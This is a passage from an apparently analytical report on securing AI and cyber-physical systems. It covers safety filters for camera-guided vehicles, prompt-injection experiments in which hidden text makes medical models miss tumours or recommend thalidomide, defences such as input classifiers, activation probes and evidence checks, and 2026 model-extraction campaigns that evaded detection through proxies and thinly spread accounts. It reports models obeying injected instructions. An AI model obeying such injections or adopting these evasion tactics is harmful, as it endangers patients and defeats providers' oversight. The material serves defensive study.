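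*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) shows mathematically that faults and attacks are hard to separate using only the data at a control station, and that the data at the controlled equipment make this easier. This is a reason to log sensor readings and received commands on board the Bauza, so that someone can compare them with what the control room received and sent. According to the same study, faults and attacks can also occur together and mask each other, so finding salt on the lens doesn't rule out a patch.

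The first response should often be the same whatever the cause, as with the standing rule to stop when the camera and radar disagree. The next steps depend on the cause, and *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that the wrong remedy can increase the damage. If the radar has failed, the crew can rely on the camera and AIS. If somebody is feeding it false contacts, they may also have prepared matching AIS messages, so neither radar nor AIS is safe to rely on. An operator who mistakes an attack for dirt on the lens will clean it and sail on, perhaps without saving the recording. The opposite mistake usually causes only a delay, so it makes sense to preserve the evidence and keep a person on watch until there is a good innocent explanation.

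### Staying safe without a diagnosis

A controller can also protect itself without determining whether there is an attack. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, describe a safety filter, a program that checks each command before the vehicle carries it out and replaces the dangerous ones. It works on the assumption that an attacker may have changed every number in the camera image by up to a known limit ε:

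1. Take the image and compute the range of positions and headings that the vision model could have reported for any image within ε of it. A verification tool guarantees that this range is complete.
2. Widen the range by the model's known error without an attack. The vehicle's true state must lie inside it.
3. Test the intended command against every state in the range and the worst expected disturbances, such as wind.
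4. If the command is safe in all of them, let it through. Otherwise, substitute the command with the best worst-case result.

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. A perturbation steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the aircraft with the filter stayed on it. When the range of possible positions at one point extended beyond the runway's edge, the filter ordered the sharpest possible right turn, which was the safe direction from every position in the range.

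The guarantee fails if some of the possible positions require a left turn and others a right, because no single command would then be safe for all of them. The program therefore has to check during operation that the uncertainty is still small enough. The method is also hard to scale up. The test images had only 8 × 16 pixels, and the preparatory calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle's state.

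Like a certified model, GUARDIAN can be safe without making the operator aware of an attack. That safety is enough as long as its assumptions hold, but some attacks violate them. A patch changes a few pixels by far more than a small ε, and a false AIS message doesn't change the camera image at all.

Cross-checking could warn the operator when the assumptions fail. If an accurate radar fix puts the vessel outside the filter's range of possible positions, the attack is stronger than ε or a sensor has broken. In either case the guarantee no longer holds, and a person should take over. Rober and colleagues did not test the filter with this kind of cross-check.

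Awareness also matters when the guarantee holds. As with the rule to stop, an attacker could trigger the filter repeatedly to delay the vehicle, and the operator would have to recognise the attack to do anything about its source.

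## Hidden instructions given to medical language models

An ordinary sentence can cause a language model that helps doctors to make a mistake. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether such a sentence could make a model overlook cancer. They used models that take both images and text, and 18 images of tumours confirmed by tissue examination, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides.

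The researchers asked each model to describe the image. The attacked versions included an instruction to call the organ healthy, placed in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. When the instruction was in an image, its text was easy to read, tiny, or dark grey on black. Gemini 1.5 refused to interpret radiology images, which left four models. A physician judged whether each answer missed the tumour.

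| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The published total is 594 attacks, although the counts behind the right-hand column add up to 509.

### Instructions and data in one text

A medical language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the patient's record as a single sequence of text, and computes its answer from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts priority. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so the model can still follow an instruction in the patient's record.

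Programs can reliably prevent a similar problem in databases by sending commands and values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. As *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out, someone who tampers with stored data can therefore give the model instructions. Attackers can also hide text in guidelines that a system looks up and pastes into the prompt.

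A filter shouldn't delete every request in a record, because many are legitimate. For example, a doctor may write a referral letter asking the radiologist to look for a recurrence, and the model should take that request into account.

### What a clinician would have seen

Some answers in the oncology test reported no abnormalities but added that the model had ignored them "as instructed". A doctor who read this would have had direct evidence of tampering. Clusmann and colleagues scored both these answers and refusals as harmless, so the published rates don't show how common such answers were.

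When an attack succeeded, the model gave a wrong diagnosis without any such remark. A missed tumour is weak evidence of an attack, because the models often miss tumours anyway. GPT-4o missed about four times as many under attack as without one. If one image in a thousand carried an injection, only about 1 in 250 of the tumours GPT-4o missed would be in an attacked image.

The doctor might not see the text in the image either. Hiding the text by making it dark grey weakened the attack on some models. The miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably because they often failed to read the text. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed the faint text about as readily as the clear text. If that is the reason, a model with sharper vision may be easier to attack with text that people overlook.

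### Later medical experiments

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with injected text and in 4 of 108 without it. The researchers then tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on one case involving a pregnant patient and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. They simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that adds hidden text to a message before it reaches the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack.

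The answers referred to the injected material, but a patient would probably mistake that material for the model's own medical knowledge. Lee, Jun and colleagues think the advice is hard to distinguish from a model's normal behaviour, and they recommend looking for the injection instead of filtering the answers.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (February 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 clips of surgical video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They added a line of text to the corner of the video that imitated another program's status display and gave a false finding. When the line stayed on screen throughout a clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%. In clips that showed bleeding, a false line styled as an equipment readout misled o4-mini-high as often as the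 conspicuous one did. They concluded that surgeons watching the display are not a sufficient safeguard.

The location of the injected text seems to matter a good deal. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 open models on medical questions. Depending on the model, text injected into the user's question led to seriously harmful answers in 64% to 99% of cases, compared with 2% to 64% for text injected into a retrieved document. The gap is uncertain because more than a quarter of the grading model's verdicts were unreadable, and the researchers counted those as harmful.

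Attack success rates vary widely in tests of general agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injections in material the agent read succeeded about two-thirds of the time against GPT-5.2 and roughly a tenth of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. Rates were lower in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital can't rely on these low per-attempt rates, because entrants who kept trying got Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 target behaviours at least once. All five thalidomide attacks, in which the attacker could rewrite the patient's own message, also succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

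### A classifier on the input

The most direct way to detect an injection is to run a separate program over everything the model is about to read. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compared several such programs on medical exam questions. They ended each patient record with an added passage that argued for a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of attack they used, two gave the model an instruction and six tried to persuade it, for example with an invented expert opinion.

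The table shows results for MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model can discuss a case. Its two versions ran on Qwen3.8-27B, probably the newest model in these medical tests, and on the older Llama-3.3-70B. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer to the one the attacker chose.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
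| PromptGuard 2 (flags the record) | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (flags the record) | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor (finds and removes injected text) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Check of clinical judgments | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the agents gave little protection because they all read the same injected passage. In teams using Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of the records without an attack and almost two-thirds with one. A doctor should not take the agents' agreement as a sign that the record is sound.

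PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel rarely raised false alarms here. The system does not answer flagged records, yet its accuracy on the 591 unattacked records was the same with and without these detectors, so they apparently flagged none that it would have answered correctly. The false-positive rate on such records is therefore below about 0.6% (95% confidence), but it may differ for real patient notes, which are longer and messier than exam questions.

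The larger problem is that the classifiers miss persuasive text. The best existing defences stopped both kinds of injected instruction, but a note citing expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor flagged nothing in two other medical collections, where the injected texts persuade rather than instruct. This is understandable, since a colleague's mistaken recommendation would contain the same kind of sentence.

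Lee, Jang and Choi tested an input guard that removes suspicious commands from the user's question. On Qwen-2.5-72B, it lowered the rate of seriously harmful answers from 66% to 51%, and wrongful refusals of harmless questions stayed at about 3%. A stronger defence, which combined the guard with a program that cleans retrieved documents, raised wrongful refusals from 16% to 34% on the medical model Meditron-70B.

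### A probe inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. A developer records these activations for clean documents and for documents with injections, then trains the probe to distinguish the two sets. The detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to an image classifier works in the same way.

A probe might recognise that a model is treating part of a record as an order even if the wording is new. But like Metzen's detector, it may miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. A false laboratory value is especially hard for a probe to catch, because the model processes it as data, just as it would a true one. A hospital that rents its model would have to ask the developer for a probe and for the probe's false-positive rate on medical records.

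The medical experiments give no such rate because they examined only the models' inputs and outputs. The surgical study does suggest that an injection affects more than the final answer. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding, and the false line corrupted these assessments too. For example, o4-mini-high judged the flow correctly in 73% of runs without the attack and in 37% with it. The activations may contain a corresponding trace, but written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect them, and a probe would still have to distinguish such a trace from an ordinary mistake.

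### Checks on actions and decisions

Another approach checks whether the model's actions serve the user's request. MELON, for instance, runs the agent again with the user's task hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from something it read. For example, a doctor might ask an agent to summarise a referral letter, and the agent might send the patient's record to an outside address. If it also sends the record with the doctor's request hidden, the letter probably contains an injection.

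MELON comes from research on general agents and would have helped little in the oncology test. The model took the right action by describing the image, as the doctor had asked, but the description was wrong, so a medical check has to examine the content.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a model's intermediate assessments contradict its verdict. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well this could work. Under attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the wrong verdict on bleeding in 23% of runs, but got its most reliable assessment wrong in only 10%. So in at least 13% of runs that assessment was right and the verdict was wrong, which means the check could have caught more than half of the wrong verdicts. All the clips in these runs showed bleeding, so the figures don't measure how often the check would raise a false alarm.

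Sakib and colleagues check whether the evidence supports the decision. Their program works in four steps:

1. It separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. It asks whether any judgment in the record supports the system's decision. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, it checks each judgment against the findings alone.
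4. It removes the unsupported judgments, and the system decides again.

The researchers noticed that a model often rejects an injected passage when asked about it separately. In 84% to 89% of the records where the system had followed the injection, the same model rejected the passage when its only task was to compare the passage with the findings.

Clusmann and colleagues had earlier tried using a second copy of the model as a supervisor, with instructions to look for malicious content in the image. This did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The models were older, but the supervisor was also not an independent check, because it had to look at the image containing the injection and read the first model's answer. Similarly, when Sakib and colleagues skipped the first step and let the injected text count as evidence for itself, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of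 cases instead of 10%.

On records without injected text, the program intervened in about 1% of cases and changed 0.2% of the correct answers. These rates may be higher in a hospital, where records are full of colleagues' opinions. When the researchers added a true note pointing to the right answer, the check lowered the accuracy of the Qwen version of MDAgents from 98% to 93%. On the hardest questions, the check lowered accuracy with the true note from 83% to 52%, because the checking model often lacked the knowledge to confirm the note.

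Detection scores generally fall when attackers adapt to the defence. Attackers who could rewrite their text up to five times after seeing the answer succeeded against this defence in 27% to 35% of cases. The check also assumes the findings are accurate, so it does not protect against a forged laboratory value.

### The model's own report

Models sometimes mention an attack without being asked. Besides the remarks in the oncology test, Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned of inconsistent watermarks in the surgical videos. Such a warning takes no effort from the operator and can identify the altered part of the input. Its absence is only weak evidence that the input is safe, because an attacker who controls the model's answer may also be able to suppress the warning.

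A model can resist an injection without reporting it. In *Bad Memory* (2026), an attacker planted rules in the notes that general agents keep between sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised one planted rule and refused to follow it, but left the user to delete it, so the rule remained in later sessions. GPT-5.2 never carried out one of the attacks, yet it didn't identify the planted text as malicious and moved it to another file. An operator who counted only successful attacks would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

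Poor work can be a sign of a failed attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of general agents, a grading model judged only 8.4% of attacked runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 to be compromised, but Haiku's score for doing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An operator might notice the decline without knowing its cause.

### A stated aim and an unknown author

Once someone finds an injected instruction, the attacker's intent is often easy to see, because the instruction has to state what the model should do. Anyone who found the instruction in the oncology images would have known that the attacker wanted the model to miss the tumour. If the attacker alters pixels instead, the defender has to infer the target, as AdvMind does from a stream of queries.

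A hidden instruction is also easier to isolate than a faint image perturbation. A defender can delete the sentence, leave the rest of the record unchanged, and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the sentence was responsible. With a perturbation, the defender first has to estimate the original image.

The attacker's motive may remain unclear. In some of the conversations that Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated, the injected text promoted red ginseng. Such text would suggest that a seller planted it, though a competitor could also plant it to discredit the seller.

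Intent is harder to judge when a note makes a false claim but gives no instruction, because the wording can't show whether somebody planted it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) includes a test case in which a scan from two days earlier, showing no clot in the lungs, appears beside a current AI alert. Such a scan can mislead a model even when everyone involved acted honestly. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine leading models could repeat false medical claims as true when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes.

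The wording of a hidden instruction doesn't usually identify its author either, because anyone can type a sentence, whereas a computed perturbation may carry traces of the tools used to make it. Some instructions do contain a clue. One attack in the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* redirected confidential emails, which requires supplying an address to send them to, although that address may be disposable.

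How the hidden text arrived is often a better clue. Clusmann and colleagues list several possible routes, including a disc or server from an outside radiology practice, a malicious browser extension and the connection to the company that runs the model. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to record where each document came from and keep the exact input the model received. Knowing the route also helps the hospital work out what else may be affected. A browser extension can alter the same user's next conversation. A compromised imaging provider may have sent altered scans of other patients, which the hospital should find and reread.

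## Extraction campaigns against OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used account records to detect, describe and attribute large campaigns of extraction, the unauthorised copying of a model through its answers. Companies that rent out models over the internet have these records because every request arrives through an account. A hospital has less information to start from, and may struggle to work out how a document with a hidden instruction reached its model.

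OpenAI's and Anthropic's services are not safety-critical. Copying an answer doesn't endanger anyone at that moment, so the companies could investigate for weeks. But their methods would suit any model that people reach through accounts, such as a diagnostic service that several hospitals share. They wouldn't help a vessel's crew against a printed patch, because showing something to a camera doesn't require an account.

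Extraction, and the measures against it, can also affect safety-critical operators who rent a model. WaterISAC, the US water sector's security network, says in its notice *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that utilities increasingly use AI to analyse logs and spot anomalies. It suggests that utilities ask AI vendors how they detect and respond to account abuse and data extraction.

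### A harmless prompt sent thousands of times

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting the capabilities of its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

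One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. A business consultant might write the same prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Somebody training a model wants many answers of the same kind, far more than a consultant needs to analyze one set of data.

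The number of requests per account would have been a poor way to detect these campaigns. In the February campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach alone. Later campaigns spread some of their traffic even more thinly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites a ten-day period in which, according to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day.

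A provider can still find such a campaign by counting how many accounts do the same unusual thing. If about 100 accounts use a particular wording on a normal day and the number suddenly rises to 600, something has changed, even if each account sent only one request. The cause could be innocent, such as an online course that told its students to try the prompt, so the provider needs further evidence that the accounts are part of one campaign. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

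Attackers can make an extraction campaign harder to recognise by buying access through proxy services, which forward requests from many customers. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which also made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

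In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the number of accused laboratories at seven. The largest campaign, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock.

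That campaign was also easier to recognise as a single effort. All the accounts used the same prompt, designed to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic could not have linked the accounts this way if the attacker had varied the wording.

### OpenAI's account of July

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes attempts to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. Few customers have any reason to request this record, so a single request for it is better evidence of an attack than a prompt about data analysis.

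The activity began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, about four each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation uncovered related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and that OpenAI had fully disrupted the cluster by July 28.

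These dates don't show how quickly OpenAI noticed the campaign, because it may have found the earliest requests later by searching old logs. How much the operators obtained is also unclear. OpenAI described the requests as attempts that did not necessarily succeed, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company gave no success rate and didn't identify the models under attack.

OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. It was unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single actor and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, so its account doesn't support attributing all 15,000 users to Moonshot. Independent security researchers had also tested related weaknesses in early July before reporting them to the companies concerned, so an unusual request can come from someone who wants to fix the problem.

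OpenAI followed this in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes combining automatic classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts. The company also tested whether automated attackers could recover protected reasoning from an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At those rates, about 8,600 of the 16,000 requests in July would have succeeded under the old safeguards and about 32 under the new ones.

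Real attackers may do better or worse than OpenAI's automated ones. The result also concerns only protected reasoning, and an attacker can still train a model on ordinary answers, though that model would probably learn less. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

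O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning too, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. He acknowledges that reasoning can be misleading, but someone supervising an agent may have little else to go on before it takes a harmful action. Hiding the reasoning to prevent extraction can therefore reduce the customer's own situation awareness.

### What the requests suggest about intent

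Extraction doesn't alter an input, so the question of what was changed hardly applies. The nearest equivalent is what the attacker took. A provider with full logs is unusually well placed to determine this, since it can look up every answer it gave to the accounts involved. It is harder to establish what happened to those answers afterwards.

Anthropic found that the three laboratories' requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, the skills that most distinguish Claude from other models. These topics are only moderate evidence of intent, because honest customers presumably pay for the same skills.

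In some of its more revealing requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would let Claude serve as a reward model, a program that scores another model's attempts during training. A company testing its own chatbot might ask for similar grading, but it probably wouldn't also ask Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

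Intent is harder to infer when the requests come from real people. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live customer conversations through Claude and trained their own models on the responses. Such conversations are as varied as a legitimate company's traffic, and the two labs could also have forwarded them just to give their customers better answers.

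This is another case of non-identifiability, since answering customers and training a model would both produce the same stream of questions. The attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning are somewhat more helpful for telling the two purposes apart, because the reasoning would be valuable for training a model but a customer waiting for a reply doesn't need it. An operation could also have both purposes, as Anthropic alleges.

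### From accounts to an organisation

DARPA's programme tried to trace altered inputs to a toolchain. Account records can lead investigators to a person or an organisation, because account holders have to pay and connect from somewhere. Anthropic based its attributions to the three laboratories on network addresses, infrastructure and the metadata sent with requests. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

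The attribution consists of several links, and some have much better support than others:

| Link | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One account to another | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, identical prompts | Unrelated customers may use the same proxy service |
| Accounts to people | Metadata traced to DeepSeek researchers or matching the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Someone may have copied or invented the details |
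| People to a company | Staff profiles, infrastructure, timing that matches MiniMax's product plans | Employees may act on their own |
| A company to its government | The assessment of three US agencies that China's government probably knew | Knowing about a campaign is different from ordering it |

Employees acting privately are unlikely to have run campaigns this large, one of which involved 3.4 million requests. The match with MiniMax's public product plans is weaker evidence on its own because anyone can read them, but an impostor would also have had to match the infrastructure and metadata.

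Reports from more than one company also provide evidence about who was responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI both accused Moonshot, and Just Security quotes OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain answers from US models for distillation. If the companies reached their conclusions separately, an error in one company's metadata would be unlikely to explain both accusations. But the companies also share information about suspects, and their conclusions are not independent if they rely on the same tip.

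OpenAI's wording about July does not make clear whether the people "associated with" the company were following its instructions, working for a contractor or acting for themselves. The difference hardly matters for blocking accounts, but it matters a good deal for sanctions or a lawsuit against the company.

### How the attackers reacted

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic then released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

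This reaction doesn't by itself show that MiniMax was an attacker, because honest customers also like to try new models. Once there was other evidence, however, Anthropic could expect the next release to attract the same traffic within a day. It therefore had reason to have monitoring ready at launch, since waiting on the assumption that the attackers would need several weeks to adapt would have been too late.

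Each account that Anthropic bans in a proxy network is replaced by a new one, according to the company. If a provider blocks accounts one at a time, the campaign is therefore likely to continue. The provider might do better to map the network first and then block many accounts together, but the attackers would keep collecting answers in the meantime.

### What the US agencies recommend

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from US models since at least late 2024.

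The agencies want providers to watch for particular kinds of behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several:

- use around the clock without idle periods;
- an unusual balance between a customer's subscriptions and use through programs;
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits;
- coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts;
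- sudden changes in identifying metadata.

CyberInsider adds shared accounts that connect from several network addresses, and consumer subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

Each of these indicators can have an innocent cause. A hospital's monitoring software runs all night, and a research team may share an account. An employee who travels or uses a privacy service will connect from several addresses. A combination of indicators is stronger evidence, provided they don't have a common cause. For example, moving a hospital's nightly job to a new subscription could trigger three of them at once.

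The agencies also advise model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. A campaign that looks insignificant to each company may stand out when they combine their data. Suppose a certain timing pattern normally appears in about 100 accounts at each of five providers, and that number varies by about 10 from day to day. If an attacker adds 20 accounts at each provider, the increase is only twice the usual variation, which is easy to dismiss. The combined increase is 100 accounts, in a total that normally varies by about 22 if the providers' fluctuations are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

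OpenAI has already shared information about the July campaign with government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for sharing information on the scale the agencies want. The agencies didn't specify who should convene such an exchange or what legal protection participants would need. Voluntary sharing is also separate from any legal duty to report incidents.

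### Altering a suspect's answers

The most contentious recommendation is to make the answers that suspected attackers receive less useful as training data. Providers can vary the style or give correct information through a different line of reasoning, according to Help Net Security. They can also reduce the depth of reasoning or send a suspect's requests to a less capable model without telling them.

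Secrecy is useful because an attacker who learns of the change can move to another account. But according to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures, and they switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. An ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected has no such checks and may take longer than an attacker to notice the change.

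A detector could flag many innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million active accounts, 2,000 of which belong to extraction campaigns, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 1,900 campaign accounts and 4,990 innocent ones. If all accounts were equally active, nearly three-quarters of the altered answers would go to innocent customers.

A second, independent check would reduce the number of honest customers wrongly suspected, as it does with alarms on single inputs. For example, the provider could act only on flagged accounts that also share a payment method with a known fraudulent account, although honest customers who bought access through the same reseller might also share that payment method.

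The harm to an innocent customer depends on how the provider alters the answers. A change of style or a different correct explanation does little harm. Shallower reasoning or a weaker model can produce wrong answers, and a utility that uses the model to look for anomalies might then miss one. Its staff would probably blame the model or their own prompt, because nobody had told them about the change.

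A safety test could go wrong in the same way. Before using a rented model, a hospital might open a new account and submit thousands of similar questions, which looks much like extraction. If the provider secretly switched the hospital to a weaker model, the hospital would be testing the wrong model. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to models. That would protect evaluators the provider knows about, but might not protect a hospital running its own test.

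Even a correctly identified fraudulent account can carry requests from innocent people, because proxy services mix traffic from different users. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that users of the Chinese chatbots did not know their requests went to Claude. A person who asked one of these chatbots about a medicine could receive a deliberately weakened answer because the request passed through such an account.

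Descriptions of the advice differ on how sure a provider should be of an extraction attempt before altering answers. The summary by NSA, CISA and FBI refers to suspected attempts. CyberInsider says the measure is for high-confidence cases, while Help Net Security distinguishes suspected operators from confirmed ones but reports secret changes to answers for both.

An open measure seems better for accounts that are only suspected. A provider can limit the number of requests, ask for proof of identity, or suspend the account and offer an appeal. An innocent customer then knows that something is wrong and can switch to another system. This also warns attackers, but they check for interference anyway. SecureWorld observes that the advisory has given honest high-volume customers reason to wonder whether their provider is secretly downgrading their answers.

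### Disputed evidence and blurred boundaries

In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. The US government, however, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

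Moonshot's denial and the access records may both be accurate, because the records can show that somebody collected answers but not that a particular model learned from them. Investigators would probably need Moonshot's training data, or evidence from people who had seen it, to establish that a model had learned from the answers.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. OpenAI gave no technical grounds for attributing the core of the July activity to people linked to Moonshot, and told a reporter it was withholding further details "for security reasons", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Anthropic's February announcement lists types of evidence without reproducing the underlying records. The companies have good reasons to withhold details, since publishing the exact clues would show attackers which ones to remove,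 and some records concern named individuals. But readers have to trust companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also used its announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The government advisory, from the NSA, CISA and FBI, is more specific but not always consistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as written can't be right. The agencies also assess that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld calls this an inference without direct evidence of state direction.

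Extraction is also hard to distinguish from legitimate work by behaviour alone. Some developers, including OpenAI, sell tools that let customers distil their models, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, condemned covert copying on an industrial scale but defended legitimate distillation in the same statement, Axios reports. A provider can't tell from a prompt whether the customer has permission, so it has to know what the customer agreed to and what the customer does with the answers.

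Some critics question whether the accusers are in a position to complain, or how large the threat is. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media companies are suing US laboratories for training models on their work without permission. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks, before policymakers restrict AI models further, how much distillation contributes to the threat. Neither point shows that the campaigns didn't happen, but the answer to Sokhansanj's question affects how much harm to honest customers would be acceptable in stopping them.

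Account monitoring also misses anyone who obtains the answers second-hand, because they don't need an account. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained a model partly on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal. The vendor may have collected the transcripts from many customers who used Claude normally, in which case the provider's logs would contain no campaign. The provider would have to learn of the sale from someone involved or signs of Claude's answers in the finished model.

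## Military AI and the people who operate it

A soldier who supervises an armed vehicle may have minutes to decide whether someone has tampered with its model's input, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could spend weeks comparing account records before they named anyone. It isn't clear how often soldiers will face this problem. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian runs SABER, a DARPA programme in which red teams (people who play the enemy in a test) attack military AI. In a 2025 briefing for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, he called the operational risks of battlefield AI unknown and said that nobody had demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings.

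### SABER's combined attacks

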